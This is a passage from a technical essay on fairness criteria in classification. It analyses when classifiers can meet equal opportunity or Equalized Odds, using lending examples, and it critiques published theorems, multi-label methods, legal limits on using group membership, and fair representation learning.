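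The same argument, starting from approving everyone, shows that this is the best compliant choice if and only if

Σ wₐ(2 − 1/iₐ) ≥ 0.

A constant guess is therefore optimal under equal opportunity exactly when one of these two sums is at least zero. In the example with 800 people, the second sum is 0.2625 × (2 − 1/0.45) + 0.3875 × (2 − 1/0.75), which is 0.2.

The simpler condition, that every sₐ is above one half and every iₐ is below it, makes all the terms in both sums negative. But the sums can also be negative when this condition fails. In the uncoupled population, everyone in group 0 has a chance above one half and everyone in group 1 has a chance below it, so the condition fails in both groups. The sums are still about −0.25 and −0.85, and the lender can reach 67% under equal opportunity, compared with 50% for a constant.

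Group sizes matter because a gain in a large group can outweigh a loss in a small one. Suppose that group 0 in the example made up 90% of the population instead of half, with the same chances as before. Approving everyone would then be right for 55% of people, and the best classifier that meets equal opportunity would be right for 58.3%. It would refuse everyone without the feature and about three in ten of the people in group 1 who have it.

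### The condition for Equalized Odds

Pinzón and colleagues say that their results can be extended to Equalized Odds. The impossibility theorem does extend, but their sufficient condition does not, because one group cannot make up for another in the same way under Equalized Odds.

Suppose first that the overall base rate π is at most one half. A classifier then beats a constant guess exactly when t/f > (1 − π)/π, a test the bank's fraud flags failed. Within any group, t/f is an average of the likelihood ratios of the people the lender approves, so it cannot exceed the highest likelihood ratio in that group. The lender can therefore beat a constant guess only if every group has a feature value with a likelihood ratio above (1 − π)/π.

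This condition is also sufficient. The lender can first approve only the people with the highest likelihood ratio in their group. In groups where t/f is higher than in some other group, it can then add approvals at random until all groups have the same t/f. Finally, it can scale down the approval probabilities until the false-positive rates match, which leaves t/f unchanged. The resulting rule meets Equalized Odds and has a t/f above (1 − π)/π.

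When π is at least one half, the best constant guess is to approve everyone, and the lender can improve on it only by refusing some people. A compliant classifier can do this only if every group has a feature value with a likelihood ratio below (1 − π)/π. If π is exactly one half, both versions of the condition require only that features and label be dependent in every group, so any population that allows an informative compliant classifier also allows one that beats a constant guess.

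Equivalently, by Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio above (1 − π)/π means that a person with this feature value would be more likely positive than negative if their group had the whole population's base rate. Equal opportunity lets the lender use people's actual chances of being positive, which include any advantage from their group's base rate, but Equalized Odds removes that advantage.

Under Equalized Odds, a single group, however small, can prevent any classifier from doing better than a constant guess. The group's size matters only because it affects the overall base rate.

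The condition does not determine how large the improvement is. Suppose that in every group the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed, with means one standard deviation apart. The likelihood ratio increases without limit with the score, so the condition holds for any base rate. With a base rate of 1%, however, the lender gains only by approving people with a likelihood ratio above 99, and only about one positive in 50,000 has such a score. The best compliant classifier is therefore only negligibly more accurate than refusing everyone.

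### A population that separates the two criteria

The following population of 8,000 meets Pinzón and colleagues' sufficient condition for equal opportunity but fails the condition for Equalized Odds. Group B is 10% of the population.

| | Positives | Negatives | Chance of a positive label | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the feature | 1,248 | 832 | 60% | 4.64 |
| Group A, without it | 512 | 4,608 | 10% | 0.34 |
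| Group B, with the feature | 595 | 105 | 85% | 1.42 |
| Group B, without it | 45 | 55 | 45% | 0.20 |

In both groups, the chance of being positive is above one half for people with the feature and below one half for everyone else. The most accurate classifier therefore approves only the people with the feature, all of them, and is right for 81.3% of people. Since 30% of people are positive, refusing everyone is right for 70%.

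Equal opportunity reduces the lender's accuracy only slightly. The lender can approve everyone with the feature in group A and about 76% of the people with the feature in group B, which gives both groups a true-positive rate of 0.71 and yields an overall accuracy of 79.9%. However, the false-positive rate is 0.15 in group A and 0.50 in group B.

Under Equalized Odds, no classifier is more than 70% accurate, and the lender can reach 70% by refusing everyone. To do better, it needs a likelihood ratio above 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, in both groups, but the highest in group B is 1.42. People with the feature in group B have an 85% chance of repaying mainly because 80% of their group repays. If only 30% of the group repaid, as in the whole population, their chance would be 38%. The accuracy ceiling calculated from the hardest group is 78.2%, which is too high to show that no classifier beats refusing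 everyone.

The lender can still find an informative classifier that satisfies Equalized Odds. The most informative one has a true-positive rate of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 0.61, but it is only 53% accurate because 70% of the population is negative and it approves most of them.

This result depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose refusing a repayer is c times as bad as approving a defaulter. The threshold for the likelihood ratio is then 2.33/c, and some classifier that satisfies Equalized Odds does better than both constant guesses whenever c is between about 1.65 and 6.8. c would fall in this range if the positives were patients who need treatment and the treatment were fairly harmless. Lenders usually lose more from a default than from turning away a good customer, so c is usually below 1, which makes it even harder to beat both constant guesses.

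A small tolerance also helps. If each error rate may differ by up to 0.05 between the groups, the lender can reach 72.1% accuracy by approving about a quarter of the people with the feature in group A and about 13% of those with the feature in group B. Zhong and Tandon's limit for this tolerance is 82.7%, which is higher than the best classifier achieves without any fairness requirement.

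## Labels with three or more values and numerical targets

With a yes-or-no label, an informative classifier can meet Equalized Odds whenever features and label are dependent within every group. Such dependence is not enough when the label has three values, because the groups must then match in six free probabilities instead of two. For a numerical target, such as the sum an applicant will repay, the groups must have the same distribution of predictions at every true value.

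### Three labels

Suppose a lender predicts whether each applicant will pay on time, pay late or default. Each group has 100 people with each outcome, and the lender knows one yes-or-no feature.

| Share who have the feature | Pay on time | Pay late | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Group 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

In group 0, the feature separates only the people who pay on time from the rest. In group 1, it separates only the late payers from the rest. Without a fairness requirement, the lender can classify 60% of people correctly by predicting "on time" for people with the feature in group 0, "late" for people with it in group 1, and "default" for everyone else.

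Under Equalized Odds, no rule can do better than a constant guess. Late payers and defaulters in group 0 have the feature equally often, so any rule, fixed or randomised, gives them the same mix of predictions. In group 1, the same is true of on-time payers and defaulters. Equalized Odds also requires each outcome to have the same mix in both groups, so all three outcomes must get the same mix. The prediction then carries no information about the outcome, and accuracy falls to one third.

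The lender cannot use the feature at all, even in a way that gains it nothing. If people in group 0 with the feature got different predictions from those without it, on-time payers in that group would get a different mix of predictions from defaulters.

Allowing each probability to differ by up to α between the groups raises the limit on accuracy only slightly. On-time payers and defaulters in group 1 get the same mix of predictions, so in group 0 their chances of getting any given prediction can differ by at most 2α. A similar argument covers late payers in group 1. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed (1 + 2α)/3, which is 36.7% when α is 0.05.

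Tang and Zhang say in a footnote that their result for randomised predictions extends to several classes if the proof for numerical targets is modified. The example refutes this, because features and label are dependent in both groups, but every classifier that satisfies Equalized Odds ignores the features. Their assumptions also require the label to depend on the group. The example can meet this requirement because the argument works for any mix of outcomes within each group.

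### What the groups' features must have in common

Late payers and defaulters need not be exactly alike in group 0 for the example to work. If the shares were 90%, 20% and 10% in group 0 and 20%, 90% and 10% in group 1, the features would distinguish all three outcomes in both groups, but the only compliant classifiers would still be uninformative.

Let sₐ(y) be the share of people with label y in group a who have the feature. Whatever rule the lender uses, the chance of a given prediction for these people has the form u + v·sₐ(y), a straight-line function. An informative classifier can give both groups the same chances only if the shares in one group are a straight-line function of the shares in the other. Each label gives one point, with its share in one group plotted against its share in the other, and while two points always lie on a straight line, three rarely do.

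The same idea gives an exact condition for any features when there are finitely many groups and labels. An informative classifier can meet Equalized Odds if and only if we can assign each label y a number v(y), with these numbers not all equal, so that each group has a bounded function of the features whose average among the group's members with label y is v(y), for every y.

The condition is necessary because any informative classifier that meets Equalized Odds provides such a function: the probability of some prediction whose chance varies with the true label. It is also sufficient because the lender can make one prediction with probability 1/2 plus a small multiple of the function, and another with probability 1/2 minus the same amount. The chances of these predictions then vary with the true label in the same way in every group.

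Richer features make the condition easier to meet. Suppose the lender rates each applicant's credit history as good, fair or poor, and again a third of each group has each outcome.

| | Pay on time | Pay late | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, good | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Group 0, fair | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Group 0, poor | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Group 1, good | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Group 1, fair | 10% | 80% | 10% |
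| Group 1, poor | 40% | 10% | 50% |

We cannot produce any outcome's column in either group by adding multiples of the other two. A suitable function therefore exists for any choice of v(y), and the lender can use an informative classifier that satisfies Equalized Odds. The lender classifies 60% of people correctly without a fairness requirement, and 40% with the best compliant classifier. That classifier recognises 53% of on-time payers, 53% of late payers and only 14% of defaulters. Its accuracy is low because the ratings barely distinguish one pair of outcomes in each group, and the pair differs between the groups. Equalized Odds requires the same error rates in both groups, so the classifier must distinguish both pairs poorly in both groups.

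A lender could also meet Equalized Odds by merging labels. In the example with one yes-or-no feature, suppose it counts everyone who pays, on time or late, as a repayer. In both groups, 50% of repayers and 10% of defaulters then have the feature, so approving exactly the people with the feature meets Equalized Odds for the merged label. But the merged label is too coarse to show that this rule approves 90% of on-time payers and 10% of late payers in group 0, and 10% of on-time payers and 90% of late payers in group 1.

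### A linear model with an unmeasured variable

For numerical targets, Tang and Zhang start with a linear model in which A is itself a number:

X = qA + E_X

H = bA + E_H

Y = cX + dH + E_Y.

X could be an applicant's income, H family wealth that the lender cannot observe, and Y the amount repaid. The E terms are noise, independent of each other and of A, and the small letters are constants. Substituting for H gives Y = cX + bdA + E, where E = E_Y + dE_H is the part of repayment that the lender cannot predict.

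Suppose the lender predicts αA + βX with β ≠ 0, income affects repayment (c ≠ 0), and A and Y are dependent, which here means qc + bd ≠ 0. Under some smoothness conditions on the noise, the prediction then violates Equalized Odds unless E_X and E are both normally distributed (Tang and Zhang, Theorem 1).

The proof works backwards from the prediction to the noise. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant does not affect compliance, so we can consider X + kA, where k = α/β. If the prediction is ŷ, the noise terms must have been

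e_X = ŷ − (q + k)a and e = y − cŷ − (bd − ck)a.

Since A, E_X and E are independent, the logarithm of the joint density of A, prediction and target is a sum of three terms, one for each of them. The prediction is independent of A given Y only if this sum splits into a part without a and a part without ŷ. Its mixed second derivative in a and ŷ must therefore be zero, which gives

c(bd − ck) g″(e) = (q + k) h″(e_X),

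where g and h are the log densities of E and E_X.

If y varies while a and ŷ stay fixed, the right side does not change, so g″ on the left must be constant, which makes E normal. The right side is then constant for all values too, which makes E_X normal. The alternative is that both sides are zero, which would require k = bd/c and k = −q. Both can hold only if qc + bd = 0, which the theorem excludes.

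If both noise terms are normal, one ratio of coefficients works. According to Corollary 9, the prediction complies if and only if

α/β = (bcdσ_X² − qσ_E²) / (c²σ_X² + σ_E²),

where σ_X² and σ_E² are the variances of E_X and E. A itself can have any distribution. The formula has a simple interpretation. Among people with the same Y, average income still rises or falls with A, and the term αA exactly cancels this trend. With normal noise, the trend in the average is the only way in which A affects the distribution of X given Y, so cancelling it is enough.

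The weights that satisfy Equalized Odds can be far from the most accurate ones. In their simulations, Tang and Zhang set q = 0.7, b = 0.6, c = 0.9 and d = 0.6. The most accurate prediction is then 0.9X + 0.36A, so the ratio α/β is 0.4. If the noise were normal with the same variances as the uniform noise they used, Equalized Odds would require a ratio of about −0.07.

With other kinds of noise, the same ratio removes the correlation between prediction and A at a given Y, but other dependence remains. For example, if the noise is uniform, A and Y limit the possible values of X to a range whose width changes with A. Adding a multiple of A shifts this range but cannot change its width. Tang and Zhang fitted linear predictions under a correlation constraint that Woodworth and colleagues had proposed. They used uniform noise and then Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than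 normal noise. In both cases, the predictions still visibly depended on A over a narrow range of Y.

### Fixed predictions in general

Theorem 1 covers only linear predictions, so a curved function of A and X might comply where every linear one fails. Tang and Zhang's Theorem 2 gives the condition for any fixed prediction f(a, x). For every true value y and every output ŷ, the quantity

Q(a, y, ŷ) = ∫ δ(ŷ − f(a, x)) p(x | a, y) dx

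must be the same for all a. The delta function δ picks out the feature values that lead to the output ŷ, so Q is the density of that output among people with group a and true value y. This is Equalized Odds written out for fixed predictions, like the totals of shares in the yes-or-no case.

The condition is hard to meet because one function has to work for all true values. If everyone had the same true value, the lender could replace each person's income with its rank within their group, and the predictions would match across groups. But the right adjustment usually depends on the true value Y, which the lender does not know.

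As with yes-or-no labels, any function of X alone complies if the features have the same distribution in every group given the target. Xu (2026) proves in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* that if every combination of group and target value can also occur, no compliant prediction carries more information about the target than the best prediction from X alone. This result covers both labels and numerical targets.

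Randomising may also matter more for numerical targets than for labels. When features are continuous, a theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz lets fixed rules replace randomised ones, but only if there are finitely many feature distributions. A numerical target has a separate distribution for each of its infinitely many values, so the theorem does not apply.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

Tang and Zhang's Theorem 3 concerns randomised predictions when A, X and Y are all continuous. It assumes that Y depends on A and on X, and still depends on X once A is known. They conclude that some prediction then meets Equalized Odds non-trivially, but only in the weakest sense, that it depends on the inputs. Even if the theorem were true, such a prediction might give a lender no information about repayment.

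In their proof, Tang and Zhang look for a function that gives each output a weight, depending on a person's group and features. They first choose weights whose averages at each true value are equal across groups. They then turn each person's weights into probabilities by dividing them by their sum. These sums can differ from person to person, so the division can make the averages unequal across groups.

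Suppose, for example, that 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have some feature, whatever their true value. One output has weight 2 for people with the feature in group 0, weight 4 for people with it in group 1, and weight 0 for everyone else. A second output has weight 1 for everyone. Both outputs have an average weight of 1 in each group. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two weights gives the first output a probability of 2/3 for people with the feature in group 0, 4/5 for people with it in group 1, and 0 for everyone else. Its average probability is therefore 0.33 in group 0 and 0.20 in group 1.

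Repairing this step would not make the theorem true, because a continuous version of the three-label example contradicts it. Suppose Y, the lender's gain or loss on a loan, equals A plus normal noise, where A ranges from −1 to 1. When A is positive, X is the lender's gain plus normal noise, with the gain counted as zero if the lender loses money. Otherwise, X is the lender's loss plus normal noise, with the loss counted as zero if the lender gains money. This example satisfies all the assumptions of Theorem 3.

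When A is positive, X has the same distribution for every loss, so a prediction that satisfies Equalized Odds has the same chance of falling in a given range for every loss. Equalized Odds extends this to all values of A. When A is negative, X has the same distribution for every gain, so the chance is also the same for every gain. The distribution of X changes smoothly as Y passes through zero, so the two chances are equal and the chance is the same at every Y. With normal noise, a bounded function of X must be constant if its average stays the same as the mean of X moves through an interval. The prediction therefore cannot depend on X, and by Equalized Odds it cannot depend on A either.

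Theorem 3 holds in many real datasets, but sometimes because they contain an irrelevant detail that a prediction can depend on without violating Equalized Odds. For a lender that wants information about Y, the useful question is again whether every group's features can track the same non-constant function of Y.

### Experiments with numerical targets

Tang and Zhang tested randomised predictions by giving a neural network an extra input of random noise. They trained it to minimise squared error plus a penalty for dependence between the prediction and A given Y, and compared it with a network that had the penalty but no noise. They then counted how often a statistical test of conditional independence found no clear violation (a p-value above 0.05).

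| | No fairness penalty | Fixed | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, squared error | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Uniform noise, runs that passed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Laplace noise, squared error | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Laplace noise, runs that passed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The randomised networks passed far more often, at nearly the same error. A prediction that complied would pass about 95% of the time, so 8 or 9 passes in 10 are consistent with either compliance or a violation too small for the test to detect. In a related simulation, Tang and Zhang trained on 200 cases and tested on between 100 and 3,000. The randomised predictions passed often only when the test set was not too large compared with the training set.

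Both kinds of prediction had 15 to 20 times the squared error of the unconstrained model. Tang and Zhang do not report the error of a constant prediction, so the results do not show how much information about Y the predictions retained. The model's noise does not show this either, because the reported 0.003 must be on a different scale from the original units. With uniform noise, no prediction from A and X can have a squared error below 0.008 in those units.

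They also used *Communities and Crime*, a dataset with 122 features of 1,994 communities in the United States. The target is the rate of violent crime, and A is the share of residents who are African American. Over 20 random splits of the data, neural networks with random noise had higher p-values than those without it. Adding noise to linear predictions gave no such advantage.

Tang and Zhang expected this difference. A linear model can only add the same noise to everyone's prediction. If two groups' predictions have different distributions, adding the same normal noise to both leaves the distributions different. A neural network can vary the effect of the noise with A and X, just as the lender randomised more decisions in one group than in the other.

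### Recent methods for several labels

Methods for labels with three or more values usually treat Equalized Odds as a set of linear constraints. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) uses two inequalities for each combination of group, true label and predicted label. Two groups and three labels therefore require 36 inequalities, and nine groups and 20 labels require 7,200. The method adjusts the output of an existing classifier and has error bounds for finite samples.

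These bounds assume that some classifier satisfies every inequality strictly. A constant classifier does so whenever the tolerance is positive. At zero tolerance no classifier can, because each pair of inequalities becomes an equality. The guarantee therefore covers approximate compliance at any positive tolerance, but not exact compliance.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, work out the form of the most accurate classifier for a given positive tolerance. This classifier corrects the probability of each label according to the fairness constraints, then predicts the label with the highest corrected score, randomising only to break ties. They show that a solution exists by noting that constant classifiers satisfy the constraints. The solution may therefore be close to a constant classifier, as it must be in the three-label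 example when the tolerance is small.

Zhang and colleagues turned this result into two methods, one that trains with the constraints and one that adjusts scores afterwards. They tested them on Brazilian exam results, American incomes and photographs of celebrities, each with at least four labels, and on one dataset with yes-or-no labels. Overall, their methods balanced accuracy and fairness better than seven existing ones. Using both in sequence generally gave results between those of each method alone.

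*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the randomised method that Tang and Zhang used in their simulation with yes-or-no labels. The method trains a series of classifiers, each giving more weight to the constraints that the previous ones violated most. The table shows results with logistic regression on seven datasets whose labels have three or more values.

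| | Most common label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 42.7% | 60.6% | 60.5% | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| Crime | 23.8% | 47.4% | 44.7% | 0.344 | 0.244 |
| Drug use | 52.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| Law school | 41.6% | 66.6% | 68.8% | 0.073 | 0.051 |
| Obesity | 23.5% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 0.316 | 0.209 |
| Parkinson's disease | 44.6% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.239 | 0.160 |
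| Wine quality | 45.3% | 45.4% | 46.4% | 0.125 | 0.034 |

The gap shrinks in every dataset but never disappears. The largest proportional reduction is for wine, where the classifier is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label, so it had little information to lose. The results for contraceptive choice and law school are more encouraging because the classifier remains considerably more accurate than a constant guess.

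However, the reported gap can be small even when error rates differ widely between groups. For each label, Boubekraoui and colleagues compare that label with all the others combined and average the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, which can cancel out. Suppose the lender in the three-label example predicts "default" for everyone without the feature and picks "on time" or "late" at random, with equal probability, for everyone with it. The measured gap is only 0.1, even though the lender wrongly predicts default for 10% of on-time payers in group 0 and 90% in group 1.

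Xu avoids this problem by measuring violations of Equalized Odds with conditional mutual information, which is how much information the prediction gives about the group once the true label is known. This quantity is zero exactly when Equalized Odds holds, for any number of labels and groups. The method adds an estimate of it to the training objective as a penalty.

Xu also studies randomisation, but assumes an observer can see which of several fixed predictors the lender has drawn. The mixture's violation is then the average of the predictors' violations, so it is zero only if every predictor's violation is zero. In the uncoupled population, this would leave only constant predictions. The 60% accurate classifier there meets Equalized Odds only if an observer sees the decision but not the draw.

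In the hardest test, Xu predicted which of 20 occupations people had, with nine racial groups. The penalty steadily reduced the measured violation, and accuracy remained competitive with other methods, though modest for all of them. But the main dataset had only 2,576 people across 180 combinations of occupation and group, an average of about 14 in each, so chance differences look like violations. For classifiers that name a single occupation, the measured violation is too high by about 0.59 according to Xu's approximate formula, on a scale that cannot exceed 2.2. In a larger version of the test with 576,000 people, the same formula gives an overestimate of less than 0.003.

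## Decisions that may not use group membership

The randomised rules in the last few sections can give two applicants with the same features different chances of approval because they belong to different groups. A lender may be forbidden to do this, or may not know which group each applicant belongs to. It must then decide from the features X alone, which makes Equalized Odds much harder to meet.

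### Legal limits and missing data

As of 2026, several laws restrict the use of group membership. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except where the law permits it. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust job-test scores or use different cutoffs based on the same characteristics. Hardt and colleagues would use separate cutoffs to equalise true-positive rates. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) cites the end of such admissions as a reason to study classifiers that do not take group membership as an input.

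The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. The AI Act adds an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk AI systems. A lender may therefore be able to use group membership when it trains and tests a classifier, but not when it decides on an application.

Sometimes the data don't include group membership. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, describe a public set of chest X-rays that dozens of radiologists had labelled for pneumonia. The set did not include the patients' age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether a classifier trained on it had equal error rates across these groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of such cases, notes that people often use proxies instead,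 such as where someone lives.

### When a rule that ignores the group can comply

Suppose first that the lender knows the whole population, including how the features are distributed in each group, but may not use an applicant's group. Let h(x) be the probability that it approves someone with features x. Three differences between feature distributions determine what it can achieve:

s(x) = P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 0)

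d₁(x) = P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(X = x | A = 1, Y = 1)

d₀(x) = P(X = x | A = 0, Y = 0) − P(X = x | A = 1, Y = 0).

The first difference, h, compares positives with negatives in group 0. The other two, d₁ and d₀, compare the groups among positives and among negatives. If we multiply s(x) by h(x) and sum over all feature values, we get the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate in group 0. The same sum with d₁ gives the gap between the groups' true-positive rates, and with d₀ the gap between their false-positive rates. The lender wants the first sum to be nonzero and the other two to be zero.

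It can have this if and only if there are no numbers u and v such that

s = u·d₁ + v·d₀ at every feature value.

If there are such numbers, any rule that makes both gaps zero also makes t − f = u·0 + v·0 = 0, so it is not informative. If there are none, the lender can use least squares to fit s with a combination of d₁ and d₀, and call the remainder g. Then g is orthogonal to d₁ and d₀ but not to s, so approving people with probability 1/2 plus a small multiple of g(x) gives both groups the same error rates, with t above f. Either group can supply s, because the corresponding function for group 1 is s − d₁ + d₀.

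The duality theorem for linear programs also gives the largest difference t − f that a compliant rule of this kind can reach. It is half the smallest possible value of

Σ |s(x) − u·d₁(x) − v·d₀(x)|, summed over the feature values,

as u and v vary. Setting u = v = 0 gives the total variation distance in group 0, and setting u = 1 and v = −1 gives the distance in group 1. A lender that ignores the group can therefore never exceed the limit set by the group that is harder to predict, and it usually falls short of it.

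### How many feature values the lender needs

With one yes-or-no feature, each of the three functions takes two values that add up to zero, so any two that are not zero everywhere are multiples of each other. An informative rule can therefore comply only if d₁ and d₀ are both zero, meaning the feature has the same distribution in both groups given the label. The coupled population does not meet this condition. Its useful rule approved people with the feature in one group and people without it in the other, and a lender who does not know the group can comply only by treating everyone alike or deciding at random.

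van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, gives a striking case. Imagine two groups of equal size, each half positive, and a signal that reports everyone's label with 10% errors. A lender that follows the signal is 90% accurate and meets Equalized Odds. Now suppose the signal is always right in one group and wrong for 20% of the other. Following it is still 90% accurate, but the only rules that comply without using the group ignore the signal, and they are 50% accurate. A lender that knew the group could instead add errors in the first group until both had 20%, and be right for 80%.

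With three feature values, informative rules can comply in slightly more cases, but in typical populations they still can't, because every possible s is usually a weighted sum of d₁ and d₀. In the credit example from the section on fixed rules, an informative fixed rule can comply if the lender uses group membership, but only uninformative rules can comply if it ignores the group. For good, fair and poor histories, s is (0.4, 0, −0.4), d₁ is (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15) and d₀ is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), so s = (8/3)d₁ − 4d₀.

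When there are at least four values, typical populations allow an informative rule. Each further group adds two differences that the lender has to cancel, so with five groups it typically needs at least ten values. Real records usually have far more, but meeting the condition doesn't determine how informative the rule will be. The condition is also easy to misjudge from a sample. Even if s is exactly a combination of d₁ and d₀ in the population, chance differences will almost always make it look otherwise in the data.

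### An example with two features

The lender in the opening example knew only whether applicants had a steady income. Among repayers, 80% had one in both groups, but among defaulters, 30% had one in group 0 and 10% in group 1. Now suppose the lender also knows whether applicants have savings. In both groups, 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters do, whatever their income. The table shows the highest accuracy the lender can reach.

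| The lender uses | No fairness requirement | Equalized Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.5% | 55% |
| Income and savings | 81.5% | 70% |
| Income and group | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Income, savings and group | 81.5% | 75.3% |

A lender that uses only income can do no better under Equalized Odds than refuse everyone. If it also uses savings, it can approve exactly the people who have savings, which gives both groups a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.3.

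This rule ignores income, although income is the better predictor. The lender could use income and still comply, but only by favoring some steady earners and penalizing others. If steady earners with savings had a better chance of approval than other savers, steady earners without savings would need a worse chance than other people without savings, to keep the two groups' false-positive rates equal. That loses more accuracy than it gains. If steady incomes were also more common among one group's repayers than the other's, the lender would have two such conditions to meet and could not use income at all.

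Knowing the group never makes the best compliant rule worse. Van Rooyen proves more generally that adding noise to a lender's information, or deleting part of it, cannot lower the smallest error the lender can reach under Equalized Odds. The same is true without a fairness requirement.

### Rules that infer the group

A lender barred from using group membership can still use features that reveal it. If the features determined everyone's group, the condition above would reduce to the one for lenders that can use group membership. That condition requires the features and label to be dependent within each group.

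Between the two extremes, the best rule depends on how strongly an applicant's features suggest each group. The rule needs only four probabilities for each applicant, one for each combination of group and label given the features, because nothing else about the applicant affects accuracy or either gap. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) gives a method for adjusting a classifier to meet Equalized Odds with or without access to group membership. For numerical targets, Tang and Zhang use a simpler method that leaves the group out of the model's inputs and uses it only in training, to calculate the penalty for unfairness.

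Hou and Zhang work out how much ignoring the group worsens decisions under equal opportunity. Their best rule raises or lowers the cutoff for each applicant according to how much more likely the applicant is to belong to one group than the other. The size of the adjustment depends on a multiplier, which is at most 1 when the lender knows the group. Without the group, the multiplier can grow in proportion to 1/α as the permitted gap α shrinks, because the lender has to move many cutoffs a long way to change the groups' rates slightly. The multiplier also magnifies any error in the estimated group probabilities.

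In their main simulation, with five features, tightening the permitted gap in true-positive rates from 0.20 to 0.08 raised the lowest possible error from 15.5% to 16.1% with group access, and from 21.7% to 26.3% without it. At the tighter limit, their method, which learned from 2,000 records, had an error of 18.3% with group access and 31.2% without it. Without group access, its gap stayed below 0.091 in 95% of runs, close to the limit of 0.08. The corresponding figures for two earlier methods were 0.157 and 0.202.

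On the Adult census data, with gender as the group, the error was about 15% whether or not decisions could use gender. This is only weak evidence that ignoring the group adds little error in practice, because meeting the constraint added almost no error on this dataset in either case.

A lender cannot assume that rules like these comply with a legal ban on considering the group. The rules never take the group as an input, but they treat people differently according to how strongly their features suggest group membership.

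### Learning features that hide the group

A lender can replace the features X with new ones, Z, that contain less information about the group, instead of constraining each decision. A trained program called an encoder calculates Z from X. This lets anyone build an ordinary classifier on Z without knowing the groups or thinking about fairness.

Many early methods tried to give Z the same distribution in both groups. When this succeeds, every classifier that uses only Z meets demographic parity, so it must make errors when the groups' base rates differ.

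Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, instead made Z look the same in both groups among positives, and likewise among negatives. Every classifier on Z then meets Equalized Odds, and different base rates no longer force errors. They trained the encoder against two adversaries, programs trained to predict the group from Z, one for people with positive labels and one for those with negative labels. The method needs the group during training but not afterwards. On balanced data, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier encoders. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only one to give both groups equal overall error rates, but it lost accuracy.

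The existence condition also determines whether such features can be useful. If the encoder does not take group membership as input, any informative classifier on perfectly aligned features would be an informative rule that satisfies Equalized Odds without using the group. Conversely, the output of such a rule is itself a suitable feature. In the example above, the encoder could keep savings and drop income. If income were the only input, the encoder would have to discard all the information in it to achieve perfect alignment within each label.

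Alignment also requires knowing the label when the encoder is trained. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) extends its method from demographic parity to Equalized Odds only under this assumption. Features aligned for repayment may not be aligned for another label, such as insurance claims.

### Hiding the group overall and within each label

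Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ and every classifier built on a set of features meets both demographic parity and Equalized Odds, then those features contain no information about the label. This holds even if the encoder that produces the features sees the group. The proof uses the opening section's argument that equal error rates and equal selection rates force t = f, but applies it to whole distributions of features.

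Matsui Smola and Smola say that this theorem rules out fair feature learning as usually posed. That claim is too strong if the aim is only Equalized Odds for a known label. The method of Zhao and colleagues requires alignment within each label but not overall, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem has an approximate version, which is easiest to state for yes-or-no decisions. Let ε be the gap in selection rates, and let ρ be the gap in true-positive or false-positive rates, whichever is larger. Then in each group

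|t − f| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π₀ − π₁|.

A rule that meets Equalized Odds has ρ = 0 and lies exactly on this limit. For example, approving people with savings gives ε = 0.12 and t − f = 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. The lender can reduce the gap in selection rates by checking savings for only a random half of applicants and refusing the rest, which halves both ε and t − f. Other fractions give the other points on the straight line down to zero. A rule more informative than the best compliant one must have unequal error rates, and the best achievable trade-off then bends below the line.

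Using informative features thus leads to larger gaps when the groups' base rates differ. When t − f is 0.3, the two gaps must add up to at least 0.060 in the Adult data, where the base rates differ by 19.9 percentage points, and at least 0.026 in census data from California, where they differ by 8.6 points.

### How existing encoders performed

Matsui Smola and Smola tested three encoders, published between 2013 and 2016, on these two datasets and COMPAS. They note that no result could exceed the limit, because the inequality holds by arithmetic for any set of records. Most results were far below the limit, so the encoders allowed much more unfairness than the information they kept made necessary.

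A linear program that chose randomised cutoffs for an ordinary score came closer to the minimum unfairness. On new records, its most informative rule designed to meet Equalized Odds had 1.09 times the minimum unfairness for its t − f on Adult and 1.005 times on the California data. On COMPAS it had 1.87 times the minimum, but the test there was too weak to tell whether the rule's unfairness was really above the minimum. But the program used separate cutoffs for each group, so a lender that must ignore group membership could not obtain these results.

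With scores built on the encoders' features, the same program reached between 93% and 98% of the t − f it had reached with the original Adult features. The encoders had preserved most of the information about income, but this does not show that they had hidden group membership.

### When the group is only estimated

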